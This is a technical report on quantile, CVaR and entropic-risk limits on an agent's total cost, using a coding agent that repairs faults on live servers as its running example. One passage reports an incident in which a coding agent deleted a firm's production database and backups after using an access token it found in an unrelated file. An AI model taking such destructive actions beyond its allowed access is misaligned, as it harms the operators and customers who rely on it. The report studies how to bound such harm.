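# Tail-risk constraints on the total cost of a run: quantiles, conditional value-at-risk and entropic risk in sequential decision making

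## Total cost over a run, and what a limit on its average leaves open

A tail-risk constraint limits how bad the worst outcomes of a random process may be, rather than its average outcome. In sequential decision making, an agent repeatedly takes an action and observes the result, and the harm it does along the way adds up to a total cost. Chance affects every step, so the total varies from run to run even when the agent and task stay the same. The standard safety requirement in the field caps the average of these totals. Tail-risk constraints instead cap some feature of the high-cost end of the distribution: a cost level that only a small share of runs may exceed (a quantile), the average over the few percent of runs with the highest costs (conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR), or an average that weights high-cost runs exponentially (entropic risk).

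Much of the mathematics comes from finance and operations research. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey for control engineers, places it between two older traditions. Risk-neutral design judges a system only by its expected cost, while worst-case design considers the most harmful outcome that bounded disturbances could produce, which can make the system too cautious to use. The survey's examples are storm drains, cancer treatment and road traffic. More recent work applies the same measures to software agents built on large language models, and this section uses one such agent to introduce the vocabulary.

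### A coding agent, step by step

Suppose a company gives a language-model agent access to its source code, a command line and the servers that its customers use, and asks it to repair a fault in a test system. The *state* is the condition of the servers and files, and everything the agent has read and done so far. An *action* is one command. Each action has a *step cost*, here the number of minutes of service that customers lose because of it. The step cost is 0 for reading a file, might be 1 or 2 for restarting a live server, and might be thousands for deleting the live database. A separate *reward* scores useful work, say one point for a repaired fault.

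A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model of such a situation. It consists of states, actions, rewards, costs, and a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′, given the present state s and the action a. Its defining assumption is that, given s and a, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier. An agent whose behaviour depends on its whole transcript seems to violate this assumption, and the usual fix is to include the transcript in the state. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for tool-using agents, with a state that holds the user's query, all of the workflow's output so far, and the cost to date. This makes the number of states enormous, since hardly any two transcripts are alike.

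*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) defines harm by what happens in the world, not by the wording of the agent's output. For a shopping assistant, failure might mean a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. The paper also separates the true state of the world from the text through which the agent observes it. Measuring cost in minutes of lost service follows the same principle, because a command that looks harmless can cause a long outage.

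A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions: for each state, a probability for each available action. (More general policies may consult the whole history.) One complete pass from start to finish is a *run*, or trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). Its *total cost* is the sum of its step costs:

C(τ) = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

The total cost C is random, both because the environment is random (a server may or may not come back after a restart) and because the agent samples its output. A policy therefore has a distribution of total costs, and every safety requirement below constrains that distribution.

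The distribution can have a long upper tail. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent was doing routine development work and deleted the data after finding an access token in an unrelated file. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). On the scale above, that run had a total cost of at least 1,800.

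### The usual constraint

The common way to combine usefulness with safety is to maximise one average subject to a cap on another:

maximise E[R(τ)] over policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d.

Here R is the total reward of a run, E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and d is the limit. An MDP with such a limit is a *constrained MDP*. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) brought the formulation to large neural-network policies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still presents constrained MDPs as the foundation of safe reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error under safety limits.

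A limit on the average total cost, E[C], is popular partly because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms influence one another. E[C] therefore splits into one expected cost per step, and a planner can account for cost one step at a time. For a small MDP with known probabilities, linear programming finds an optimal policy exactly. Under mild conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the present state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M such constraints and discounted costs, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a single limit, the agent may have to choose randomly between two actions in one state but can act deterministically in all others.

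### Three agents with the same average

Consider three agents that do equally useful work and differ only in their total cost.

| Agent | Total cost of a run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 100 in 1% of runs, otherwise 0 | 1 | about 10 |
| C | 10,000 in 0.01% of runs, otherwise 0 | 1 | about 100 |

In the coding example, agent A interrupts the service for one minute in every run. Agent B causes a 100-minute outage in one run out of 100. Agent C takes the service down for almost a week in one run out of 10,000 and causes no other downtime. With d = 1, all three satisfy the constraint, so the constraint does not distinguish between them.

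An agent like B can arise without bad luck or bad engineering if its errors are linked across steps. Suppose a policy takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of costing one minute. If the errors are independent, the total averages one minute and exceeds five minutes in fewer than one run in a thousand. If instead the errors all come from a wrong assumption at the start, made in 1% of runs, that spoils every later step, each step still has a 1% chance of costing one minute and the total still averages one minute, but 1% of runs cost 100 minutes, as with agent B. Statistics gathered one step at a time are the same in both cases, which is part of the case that Pan and colleagues make against guardrails that check each step separately.

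Optimisation also produces the coin-tossing agent described above. Suppose the agent can do a task slowly at no cost, or quickly for more reward but at a cost of 100 every time. A limit of 1 on the average cost lets it work quickly in at most 1% of runs, so the best policy under the constraint works quickly with probability exactly 1%. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying defect "expectation myopia", meaning that a policy can meet its limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs.

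A limit on the average does say something about the tail. If costs are never negative, runs that cost x or more contribute at least x times their probability to the average, so

P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C] / x.

By Markov's inequality, if the average is at most 1, no more than 1% of runs can cost 100 or more, and no more than 0.01% can cost 10,000 or more. Agents B and C meet these bounds exactly, so each is as bad as the constraint permits at its level of damage. Lowering d tightens the bounds, but to guarantee through the average alone that a run costing 10,000 has a chance of at most one in a million, d must fall to 0.01. That would exclude agent C, but also agent A, whose runs never cost more than a minute.

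A limit on the average suits an operator that makes a million runs and pays for every lost minute out of one large budget, since it should expect to lose about a million minutes with either agent A or agent C. A small firm that makes a thousand runs with agent C has roughly a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing its service for almost a week, and the average of 1 minute per run describes neither outcome. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives the examples of a retirement savings plan and a Mars rover's route, which are each carried out only once, so the law of large numbers does not apply. The same problem arises with any number of runs if a single loss could ruin whoever bears it, because there may be no later runs to offset that loss.

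A cap on the standard deviation could tell the agents in the table apart, but Meggendorfer objects that variance (the square of the standard deviation) counts good surprises along with bad ones, and can even reward an agent for deliberately doing worse when things go unexpectedly well. A cap on the worst possible total is too strict, because in a random environment almost any useful policy has some possible run that is disastrous. If agent A had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a total cost of 10,000, a worst-case limit would treat it exactly like agent C.

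*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured how much this matters for trained agents, using simulated robots with runs of up to 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 on total cost. A point-shaped robot trained with the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues to reach goals among hazards had an average cost of 19, inside the limit, but the worst ten of every hundred test runs averaged 139. In a task that required the robot to push a box, another method had an average cost of 20, and its worst tenth of runs averaged 204. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, so nearly all of that average came from the worst tenth of runs, as with agent B.

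Those policies were also bad at their tasks. The goal-reaching robot earned a return of 2.9, while several other algorithms earned about 25 at average costs of 47 to 52, well over the limit. So the experiment does not show a competent agent that is safe on average and dangerous in the tail. The samples are also small, with three training runs per figure and ten tail runs from each. And a low average sometimes comes with a harmless tail. On a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, one method had an average cost of 0.9, and its worst tenth of runs also averaged 0.9. The measurements do show that a low average does not determine whether the tail is harmful. Ordinary training may not correct a harmful tail, because many algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty weight that they raise when the estimated average exceeds d. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with equal averages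 produce the same correction, however different their worst runs are.

### Verifying the limit

Verifying a limit means proving that it holds, which is stronger than observing that it held in tests. The proof needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its environment), a written specification of which effects are acceptable, and a checker that proves that the policy meets the specification in that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a general proposal for AI safety on these components. For the coding agent, the world model could be an MDP with its table of probabilities, the specification could be E[C] ≤ 1, and the checker would derive an upper bound on the expected total cost and supply a proof that others can inspect. Agents A, B and C would all pass with correct proofs. Agent C's average cost really is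 1, so excluding it would take a different specification rather than a better checker or a more accurate world model.

### Conventions

From here on, C is always a cost, so higher values are worse and the dangerous tail is the upper one. Step costs are non-negative unless stated otherwise. The limit is d, and α is the *tail fraction*, the share of runs, counted from the worst, that a measure covers, so α = 5% means the worst 5%. Totals are undiscounted. Achiam and colleagues, like many others, multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1, which is convenient for learning but shrinks large costs late in a run. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 10,000 at step 500 counts as about 66.

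Papers differ on all of these conventions, and the meaning of the level is the most likely to mislead. Tetteh and Fleming use α for the tail fraction, as do Wang and Chapman. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) and *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025), α is a confidence level and the tail is the worst 1 − α, so the worst 5% corresponds to α = 0.95. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both conventions. One formula averages over the worst α of outcomes, and another, a few lines later, averages over the worst 1 − α. Misreading α can change whether an agent meets a limit. The worst 10% of agent B's runs cost 10 on average, and the worst 90% cost about 1.1 on average, so with a limit of 5 and α = 0.1, the agent fails if α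 is the tail fraction and passes if α is the confidence level.

Sign conventions also vary, and papers that work with rewards or profits put the bad tail at the lower end. For entropic risk, this report uses (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] with θ > 0, so a larger θ puts more weight on high-cost runs. Wang and Chapman write the same quantity with −θ/2 in place of θ, so risk aversion corresponds to negative θ in their formula, and θ = 1 here corresponds to θ = −2 there.

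## Quantiles and conditional value-at-risk

A limit on the average couldn't distinguish agents A, B and C because the average weights every run equally. The two measures in this section concern only the worst fraction α of runs.

### The quantile

The quantile, or *value-at-risk* (VaR), at tail fraction α is the smallest cost level that at most a fraction α of runs exceed:

VaR_α(C) = min { v : P(C > v) ≤ α }.

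Meggendorfer illustrates the definition with a total cost that takes five values.

| Total cost | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 35% | 25% | 5% | 15% |

At α = 40% the quantile is 7, because 20% of runs cost more than 7 but 45% cost more than 5, which exceeds the 40% limit. At α = 45% the quantile drops to 5, because exactly 45% of runs cost more than 5. Other definitions give 7 in this borderline case. The choice of definition can matter a good deal for agents whose costs are rare and large. For example, at α = 1%, agent B (100 minutes in 1% of runs, otherwise none) has a quantile of 0 under the definition above and 100 under the alternative.

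The constraint VaR_α(C) ≤ d is equivalent to P(C > d) ≤ α. If at most a fraction α of runs exceed d, then d is one of the levels v in the definition, so the smallest such level is at most d. Conversely, if the smallest level v is at most d, every run that exceeds d also exceeds v, and at most a fraction α of runs exceed v. A company that allows at most 5% of runs to take more than 30 minutes has therefore set a quantile limit on run time. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, build an optimisation method on this equivalence. They fix a target level, look for the policy with the best chance of meeting it, and then adjust the target.

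The quantile does not depend on how far the worst runs exceed it. If the cost of 9 in the table became 9,000, the quantile at 40% would still be 7. Meggendorfer constructs a small MDP where this affects the choice of action. At α = 15%, one action gives the lower quantile and the lower average, while the other gives the lower CVaR. The first action stays best by the quantile no matter how long the chain of costly states behind its bad outcomes is. Minimising the quantile first and then choosing the remaining policy with the shortest tail would also be a mistake, since the policies with the smallest quantile may all have long tails.

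### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average total cost over the worst fraction α of runs. Bank regulators know it as *expected shortfall*. For the table above with α = 40%, the worst 40% of runs consist of the 15% that cost 9, the 5% that cost 8, and another 20% that cost 7. That last group is only part of the 25% of runs at that level. The average is

CVaR_40%(C) = (0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.20 × 7) / 0.40 = 3.15 / 0.40 = 7.875.

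In general, with v = VaR_α(C),

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) · [ P(C > v) · E[C | C > v] + (α − P(C > v)) · v ].

The second term in the bracket adds just enough runs from the level v to make up the fraction α. A shorter definition, the average of all runs beyond the quantile, works only if no single cost level has positive probability. In the example, the runs that cost more than 7 are 20% of all runs and average 8.75, while those that cost 7 or more are 45% and average about 7.78, so neither average covers exactly the fraction α.

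The shorter definition can give impossible values if used carelessly. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with payoffs, where low values are bad. Half of all runs have payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half have a payoff of exactly 2. The uncorrected formula adds up everything at or below the quantile and divides by α. For the worst 51% of runs (α = 0.51), it gives about 2.45, although no run has a payoff above 2. The corrected formula gives about 0.53.

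An agent that usually does no harm has a cost distribution of this awkward kind, with most of the probability at exactly zero. For agent B at α = 5%, the quantile is 0. The average cost is 100 over runs above the quantile and 1 over runs at or above it. The correct CVaR is 20, because the worst 5% of runs contains the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing.

CVaR averages the costs at or above the quantile at the same α, so it is never below that quantile. A limit CVaR_α(C) ≤ d therefore implies that the quantile is also at most d. CVaR is the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0, so varying α moves the constraint continuously between two older approaches, risk-neutral and worst-case design.

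### CVaR as a minimum

The definition of CVaR refers to the quantile, which one would seem to need first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this:

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[(C − z)⁺] / α },

where (C − z)⁺ is the excess of C over z, or 0 if there is none. One can read z as a reserve of lost minutes that an operator pays for in advance at a price of 1 each. Any minute beyond the reserve costs 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The formula gives the expected bill for the best choice of reserve.

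To derive it, raise z by a small amount ε. The first term grows by ε. The excess shrinks by ε in every run that costs more than z, so the second term falls by ε · P(C > z)/α. The sum therefore keeps falling as long as P(C > z) is greater than α, and stops falling once P(C > z) ≤ α. By definition this first happens at the quantile v. Putting z = v into the expression gives

v + P(C > v) · (E[C | C > v] − v) / α,

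which rearranges to the definition of CVaR. In Meggendorfer's example with α = 40%, the expression equals 8.125 at z = 5, 7.875 at z = 7 and 8.375 at z = 8.

Rockafellar and Uryasev originally assumed that losses have no jumps. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) they extended the theory to discrete losses, which an analyst always has when working from a finite sample. With n sampled costs c₁, …, c_n, one minimises

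z + (1/(nα)) · [ (c₁ − z)⁺ + … + (c_n − z)⁺ ].

This function is convex and piecewise linear, so linear programming can find its minimum. If the losses also depend on a decision, such as how much to invest in each asset, one can minimise over the decision and z together. This joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in the decision, and every local minimum is then a global minimum.

For a tail constraint the formula has an equally useful consequence. CVaR_α(C) ≤ d holds exactly when there is some z with

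E[(C − z)⁺] ≤ α(d − z).

Once z is fixed, this constraint limits the average excess of the total cost over z. The excess depends on the whole run and is not a sum of separate step costs, which makes the constraint difficult to handle in sequential decisions.

### CVaR as a worst-case average

There is a second way to write CVaR, known as its dual form. Suppose the total cost takes the value cᵢ with probability pᵢ, and replace these probabilities with new ones, qᵢ, subject to one rule: no probability may rise to more than 1/α times its original value. CVaR is the largest average cost that such a change can produce:

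CVaR_α(C) = max of Σ qᵢcᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σ qᵢ = 1.

With α = 40%, each probability may grow to at most 2.5 times its original value. The average in the example is largest when the probability of cost 9 rises from 15% to its maximum of 37.5%, that of cost 8 rises from 5% to 12.5%, and cost 7 gets the remaining 50%. The average is again 7.875.

The minimisation formula shows that no permitted probabilities give a higher average cost than assigning as much probability as possible to the worst outcomes first. For any permitted probabilities q and any z, each cost is at most z plus its excess over z, so the average cost under q is at most z + Σ qᵢ(cᵢ − z)⁺. Since qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α, this is at most z + E[(C − z)⁺]/α. The minimum of this bound over z is the CVaR, and the worst-first assignment attains it.

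Because of the dual form, a limit on CVaR also gives some protection against errors in the model's probabilities. Xia and Pan group existing CVaR methods for MDPs by the form they start from. Some search over z and track accumulated cost, while others track the tail fraction.

### Adding costs together

Finance developed much of this theory to answer a practical question: if each of several trading desks has an acceptable risk, what follows for the bank as a whole? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure ρ should have, and gave the name *coherent* to measures that have them all. For costs, they are:

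- **Monotonicity:** if C costs no more than C′ in every outcome, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′).
- **Translation:** adding a certain cost m adds exactly m to the risk, so ρ(C + m) = ρ(C) + m.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every cost by a factor λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′), so two costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

Quantiles have the first three properties but can fail the fourth. Suppose a coding agent maintains two services and, in each run, independently has a 3% chance of causing a 100-minute outage in each one. At α = 5%, the quantile for either service alone is 0 minutes. The chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.97² = 5.91%, so the quantile of the total is 100 minutes. A team that checked each service separately against a quantile limit would approve both without any warning about the total.

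CVaR is coherent. In the same example, each service has a CVaR of 0.03 × 100/0.05 = 60, and the total has a CVaR of about 102, below the sum of 120. The dual form gives a short proof of subadditivity. Under the probabilities q that make the average of C + C′ largest, that average is the sum of the averages of C and C′, and neither of these can exceed the CVaR of that cost alone.

This argument doesn't require independence, so it also applies to the steps of a run. The CVaR of the total cost is at most the sum of the CVaRs of the step costs. The policy from the previous section has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of costing one minute. At α = 5%, each step has a CVaR of 0.2 minutes, so the total has a CVaR of at most 20 minutes. If all the errors come from one wrong assumption at the start, the CVaR of the total reaches this bound. If the errors are independent, it is only about 3.4 minutes.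 The step CVaRs are the same in both cases, so CVaR distinguishes the cases only when it is applied to the total cost of the run.

Subadditivity applies to costs added within the same run. It doesn't cover an agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, and the CVaR of such a mixture can be higher than that of either policy. For example, a policy that always costs 20 and one that behaves like agent B both have a CVaR of 20 at α = 5%. If the agent chooses between them with equal probability, the worst 5% of its runs contain 0.5% that cost 100 and 4.5% that cost 20, so the CVaR is 28. Each policy meets a CVaR limit of 20, but the coin toss between them doesn't. This can't happen with a limit on the average or a quantile. If each policy exceeds d in at most a fraction α of its runs, so does any mixture of them.

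Křetínský and Meggendorfer argue that the difference from finance arises because an agent's policy changes the random process itself, whereas an investor's choice of portfolio leaves the market's random behaviour unchanged. They show that several CVaR limits together can force an agent to act deterministically. For the payoffs they study, deciding whether any policy satisfies all the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

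### What a CVaR limit implies about extreme runs

The three agents from the previous section come out as follows.

| Agent | Average | VaR, α = 5% | CVaR, α = 5% | CVaR, α = 1% | CVaR, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (100 in 1% of runs) | 1 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| C (10,000 in 0.01% of runs) | 1 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

At 5%, the quantile ranks the agents in the wrong order for anyone worried about disasters. A limit of half a minute would exclude agent A and admit B and C. CVaR improves on this by ranking A first, but it doesn't distinguish B from C until α falls below 1%.

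The tie follows from the definition of CVaR. If at most a fraction α of runs have any cost, the worst fraction α of runs contains the policy's whole cost, and CVaR equals E[C]/α. A CVaR limit of d is then equivalent to a limit of αd on the average cost. Tail constraints are meant for rare harm, so α must be smaller than the probability of that harm for CVaR to add information about its size that the average lacks.

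A CVaR limit does bound the probability of extreme runs. For non-negative cost and any t above CVaR_α(C),

P(C ≥ t) ≤ α · CVaR_α(C) / t.

Because t is greater than the CVaR, it is also greater than the quantile, so the runs that cost t or more all belong to the worst fraction α of runs. That fraction contributes α · CVaR_α(C) to the average cost. The runs that cost t or more contribute at least t · P(C ≥ t) of this, and the others in the worst fraction contribute at least 0. Dividing by t gives the bound P(C ≥ t) ≤ α · CVaR_α(C) / t.

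The condition on t is necessary. Agent A's cost is always 1, so with t = 1 and α = 5% the formula would give at most a 5% probability that the cost is 1 or more, but the actual probability is 100%.

The bound resembles Markov's inequality, with α · CVaR in place of the average. For a given agent it is at least as strong as Markov's, because the worst fraction of runs can't contribute more to the average than all the runs together. For agents B and C at 5%, the two bounds are equal, because α · CVaR and the average are both 1.

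CVaR improves on a limit on the average because the operator can choose α. In the previous section, an operator who wanted the chance of a 10,000-minute outage to be at most one in a million had to limit the average to 0.01, which excluded even agent A. With CVaR, the same guarantee needs αd = 0.01, so the operator can choose α = 0.1% and d = 10. Agent A then passes easily with a CVaR of 1, while agent B fails with 100 and agent C with 1,000. At α = 5%, the guarantee would need d = 0.2, and agent A would fail again.

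A CVaR limit of d, with any α above zero, permits a catastrophe of any size if its probability is low enough. For any t greater than d, an agent that costs t with probability αd/t and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of exactly d. The permitted probability is inversely proportional to the damage, so the expected loss from such an event can stay at αd however large the event is. A quantile limit of d is weaker still, because the permitted probability stays at α for every cost above d. An optimiser can exploit the room that either limit leaves for large losses.

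### Choosing between the two

A quantile constraint is most suitable when it doesn't matter how far a run's cost exceeds d. If a firm fails whenever a run costs more than d, its owners may care only about the probability of that event, though its creditors may also care about the size of the excess. The constraint is also easy to explain, and one can check it by counting the runs that cost more than d. An estimate of CVaR also depends on how much the rarest runs cost, and a sample may contain few or none of them.

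But the quantile can hide the size of a disaster, and the quantile of a combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. It is also hard to optimise. Xia and Pan note that it is non-convex and that earlier work proved its optimisation to be NP-hard. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that minimising VaR, CVaR or the variance leads to the same portfolio if losses are normally distributed, the investor must reach a fixed expected return and α is at most 50%. This result does not cover agents B and C, whose costs are far from normally distributed.

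Banking is the largest practical case of a move from VaR to expected shortfall, another name for conditional value-at-risk. Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* to expected shortfall describes how the 1996 international rules let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. *Revised market risk framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, describes banks' trading positions going into the 2008 financial crisis as materially undercapitalised.

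The Basel Committee, which sets these rules, wrote in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) that VaR did not capture "tail risk" and that the VaR-based rules gave banks an incentive to take on such risk. It proposed expected shortfall because that measure accounts for both the size and the likelihood of losses beyond the threshold. Regulators naturally care about these losses, since any that exceed a bank's capital fall on other people.

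The Committee replaced VaR at the 99% level with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which it expected to capture a broadly similar level of risk and give more stable results. For normally distributed losses the two measures are nearly identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. For agents B and C, VaR is 0 and expected shortfall is 40. The reform's effect therefore depends on the shape of the tail, and it should be largest for banks with rare, very large losses.

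The Basel Committee adopted the change in January 2016. Under its current chapter on the *Internal models approach*, banks that use their own models must compute expected shortfall daily and calibrate it to a period of financial stress. Few trading desks may end up using their own models, however. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the latest planned reform should increase banks' use of them only slightly.

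Regulators also kept the quantile for some purposes. The *In-depth introduction* notes that they wanted to retain VaR for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with the losses that later occurred. Default risk, the risk that a borrower or issuer fails to pay, still has a VaR requirement, at α = 0.1% over one year. The Basel Committee acknowledges that standard back-testing can't directly validate a model at that level, and tells banks to rely more on indirect methods such as stress tests, which must go beyond historical events.

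## Time consistency: when the plan chosen at the start is abandoned later

An agent that chooses a plan by applying one of these measures at the start of a run can apply the same measure again partway through, when it knows more, and may then prefer a different plan. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) gives an example in which changing plans this way leaves the agent worse off whatever happens.

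### The traveller's detour

A traveller drives from A to C. Two junctions, B and B′, are each 10 minutes from A, and a 5-minute road leads from B′ to B. Traffic is normal with probability 80% and busy otherwise, and the traveller learns which it is at either junction. The last leg takes the following number of minutes.

| Last leg | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| B to C | 50 | 110 |
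| B′ to C | 60 | 70 with probability 80%, 150 with probability 20% |

The traveller wants the lowest CVaR of total travel time at α = 20%. (Osogami and Morimura call this the conditional tail expectation and write the level as 0.8.) Traffic is busy on exactly 20% of journeys, and these are the slowest journeys on every route, so the CVaR is the average travel time in busy traffic. The direct route A-B-C has a CVaR of 120 minutes. A better plan is to drive to B′ and, in busy traffic, go straight from there to C. Its CVaR is 10 + 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 150 = 96 minutes, the lowest possible. In normal traffic the plan can go through B, which takes 65 minutes in all.

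Suppose the traveller reaches B′, finds the traffic busy, and applies the same measure to the rest of the journey. The worst 20% of drives from B′ straight to C take 150 minutes, so that road has a CVaR of 150. Going through B takes 115 minutes for certain, so the traveller switches to it. In normal traffic, going through B is also quicker, at 55 minutes against 60. A traveller who re-plans at B′ therefore always takes A-B′-B-C, which lasts 65 minutes in normal traffic and 125 in busy traffic, and has a CVaR of 125 at departure. The direct route would have taken 60 or 120 minutes, five fewer in each case.

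The preference changes because "the worst 20%" covers different journeys at the two points. At A it covers all the busy journeys, fast and slow, but at B′ in busy traffic it covers only the 150-minute drives, which are 4% of all journeys as seen from A. To stick to the original plan, the traveller would have to judge the last leg at α = 100%, which means by its average.

### What time consistency requires

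A plan is *time consistent* if it is best at the start and still best, by the same measure, at every later point. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines a matching property for risk measures, one step at a time. If two streams of costs agree in the current step, and the first will be no riskier than the second under the measure at the next step, whatever happens in between, then the first must be no riskier now. CVaR lacks this property in the traveller's case. At B′ the detour through B has the lower CVaR in both kinds of traffic, and the cost of reaching B′ is the same 10 minutes, but at A the detour has the higher CVaR, 125 against 96.

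With a time-consistent risk measure, a planner can use dynamic programming. It finds the best action for each state at the last step, keeps those choices fixed while solving the step before, and continues back to the start. The resulting plan is best from the start and from every later state.

Osogami and Morimura ask that the best policy not depend on where the agent starts, a stricter condition under which every plan that is best at the start stays best. The worst-case total cost is time consistent but fails this condition. Suppose a run leads with equal probability to a state where the agent must incur a cost of 4, or to a state where it can choose a cost of 1 or 2. The worst case is 4 either way, so at the start a plan to choose 2 is as good as any other. Once the agent reaches the second state, that plan is no longer best. A planner working backwards would avoid this by choosing the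 cost of 1.

Osogami and Morimura show that neither of the two conditions on risk measures implies the other. The ordinary average and entropic risk (discussed in a later section) satisfy both.

### Limits that break along the way

Tail constraints have the same trouble. Suppose the traveller must keep the CVaR of total travel time at or below 100. At A, the plan that scores 96 complies. At B′ in busy traffic, the CVaR of the total is 160 on the planned road and 125 on the detour, so a traveller who checks the limit again finds that nothing meets it. Osogami and Morimura make the point with a variance limit of 360. The best plan has a variance of about 359 at departure and 1,024 at B′ in busy traffic. (The paper prints 1,124, but its own travel times give 1,024.)

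An agent may also reject at the start a plan that it would accept in every situation the plan leads to. In the previous section, a coin toss between a policy that always costs 20 and agent B had a CVaR of 28 at α = 5%, although each policy alone had a CVaR of 20. If the toss is instead a random event during the run, the CVaR is 28 before the toss and 20 after it, however the coin falls. An agent with a CVaR limit of 25 would therefore reject the plan before the toss but accept it afterwards. Chow and Pavone (2015) construct a similar case in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*.

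Limits on the average can also be time inconsistent, even though the average is time consistent as an objective. Chow and Pavone take an example from Haviv, in which a person has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and wants at most a 30% chance of bankruptcy.

| | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win, then squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win, then save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose, then squander | 20 | 40% |
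| Lose, then save | 10 | 20% |

The best plan at the start is to squander after a win and save after a loss. The overall probability of bankruptcy is then 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, which is within the 30% limit. But once a win has happened, squandering would break the same limit, because it makes bankruptcy certain.

Chow and Pavone's solution is to let the limit change with the state. They report that their method then chooses to save in both cases, for an average satisfaction of 12. This looks like a mistake, because their equations allow a limit of 100% after a win and 20% after a loss, which average 28%. The original plan is therefore still available, and it scores 14. It is now consistent, but only because the limit after a win allows bankruptcy to be certain.

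A limit that allows a small probability of disaster will usually be violated before the disaster happens, because the disaster becomes more probable as the agent approaches it. To avoid this, Osogami and Morimura require that any policy that meets the limit at one moment continues to meet it afterwards. A cap on the worst possible total cost satisfies this condition. For other limits, they propose requiring from the outset that the limit hold in every state the agent might reach.

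That remedy is severe. In their own example, none of the five possible plans keeps the variance below 360 at both A and B′. A CVaR limit of d on total cost, if it must hold in every reachable state including the last, always becomes the worst-case limit that tail constraints were meant to relax. The total is known at the end of a run, and the CVaR of a known number is the number itself, so no possible run may cost more than d.

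### Commit, re-plan or nest

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, distinguish three ways of using CVaR over many steps.

*Committing* means choosing the plan with the lowest CVaR at the start and carrying it out whatever happens. The tail fraction that justifies each later action then changes during the run, as it did from 20% to 100% for the traveller. The next section explains how a planner keeps track of it.

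*Re-planning* means reapplying the same α to the remaining costs at every step. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) describes this as the most common approach among practitioners, partly because a single measure is easy to specify and calibrate.

*Nesting* also keeps α fixed, but at each step it measures the risk of the next step's risk rather than the risk of the total cost. A traveller at A who uses nesting knows that the lowest remaining risk in busy traffic will be 110 at B and 115 at B′. Adding the 10 minutes it takes to reach either junction gives a nested risk of 120 through B and 125 through B′, so this traveller takes the direct route.

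| Response | Route | Normal traffic | Busy traffic | CVaR at departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | through B if normal, B′ straight to C if busy | 65 | 80 or 160 | 96 |
| Re-plan | A-B′-B-C | 65 | 125 | 125 |
| Nest | A-B-C | 60 | 120 | 120 |

Re-planning performs worst in this example. It also undermines verification, because a proof about a plan does not apply to an agent that abandons it. With a CVaR limit of 100, a checker could correctly certify the committed plan at 96, but an agent that re-planned at B′ would have a CVaR of 125.

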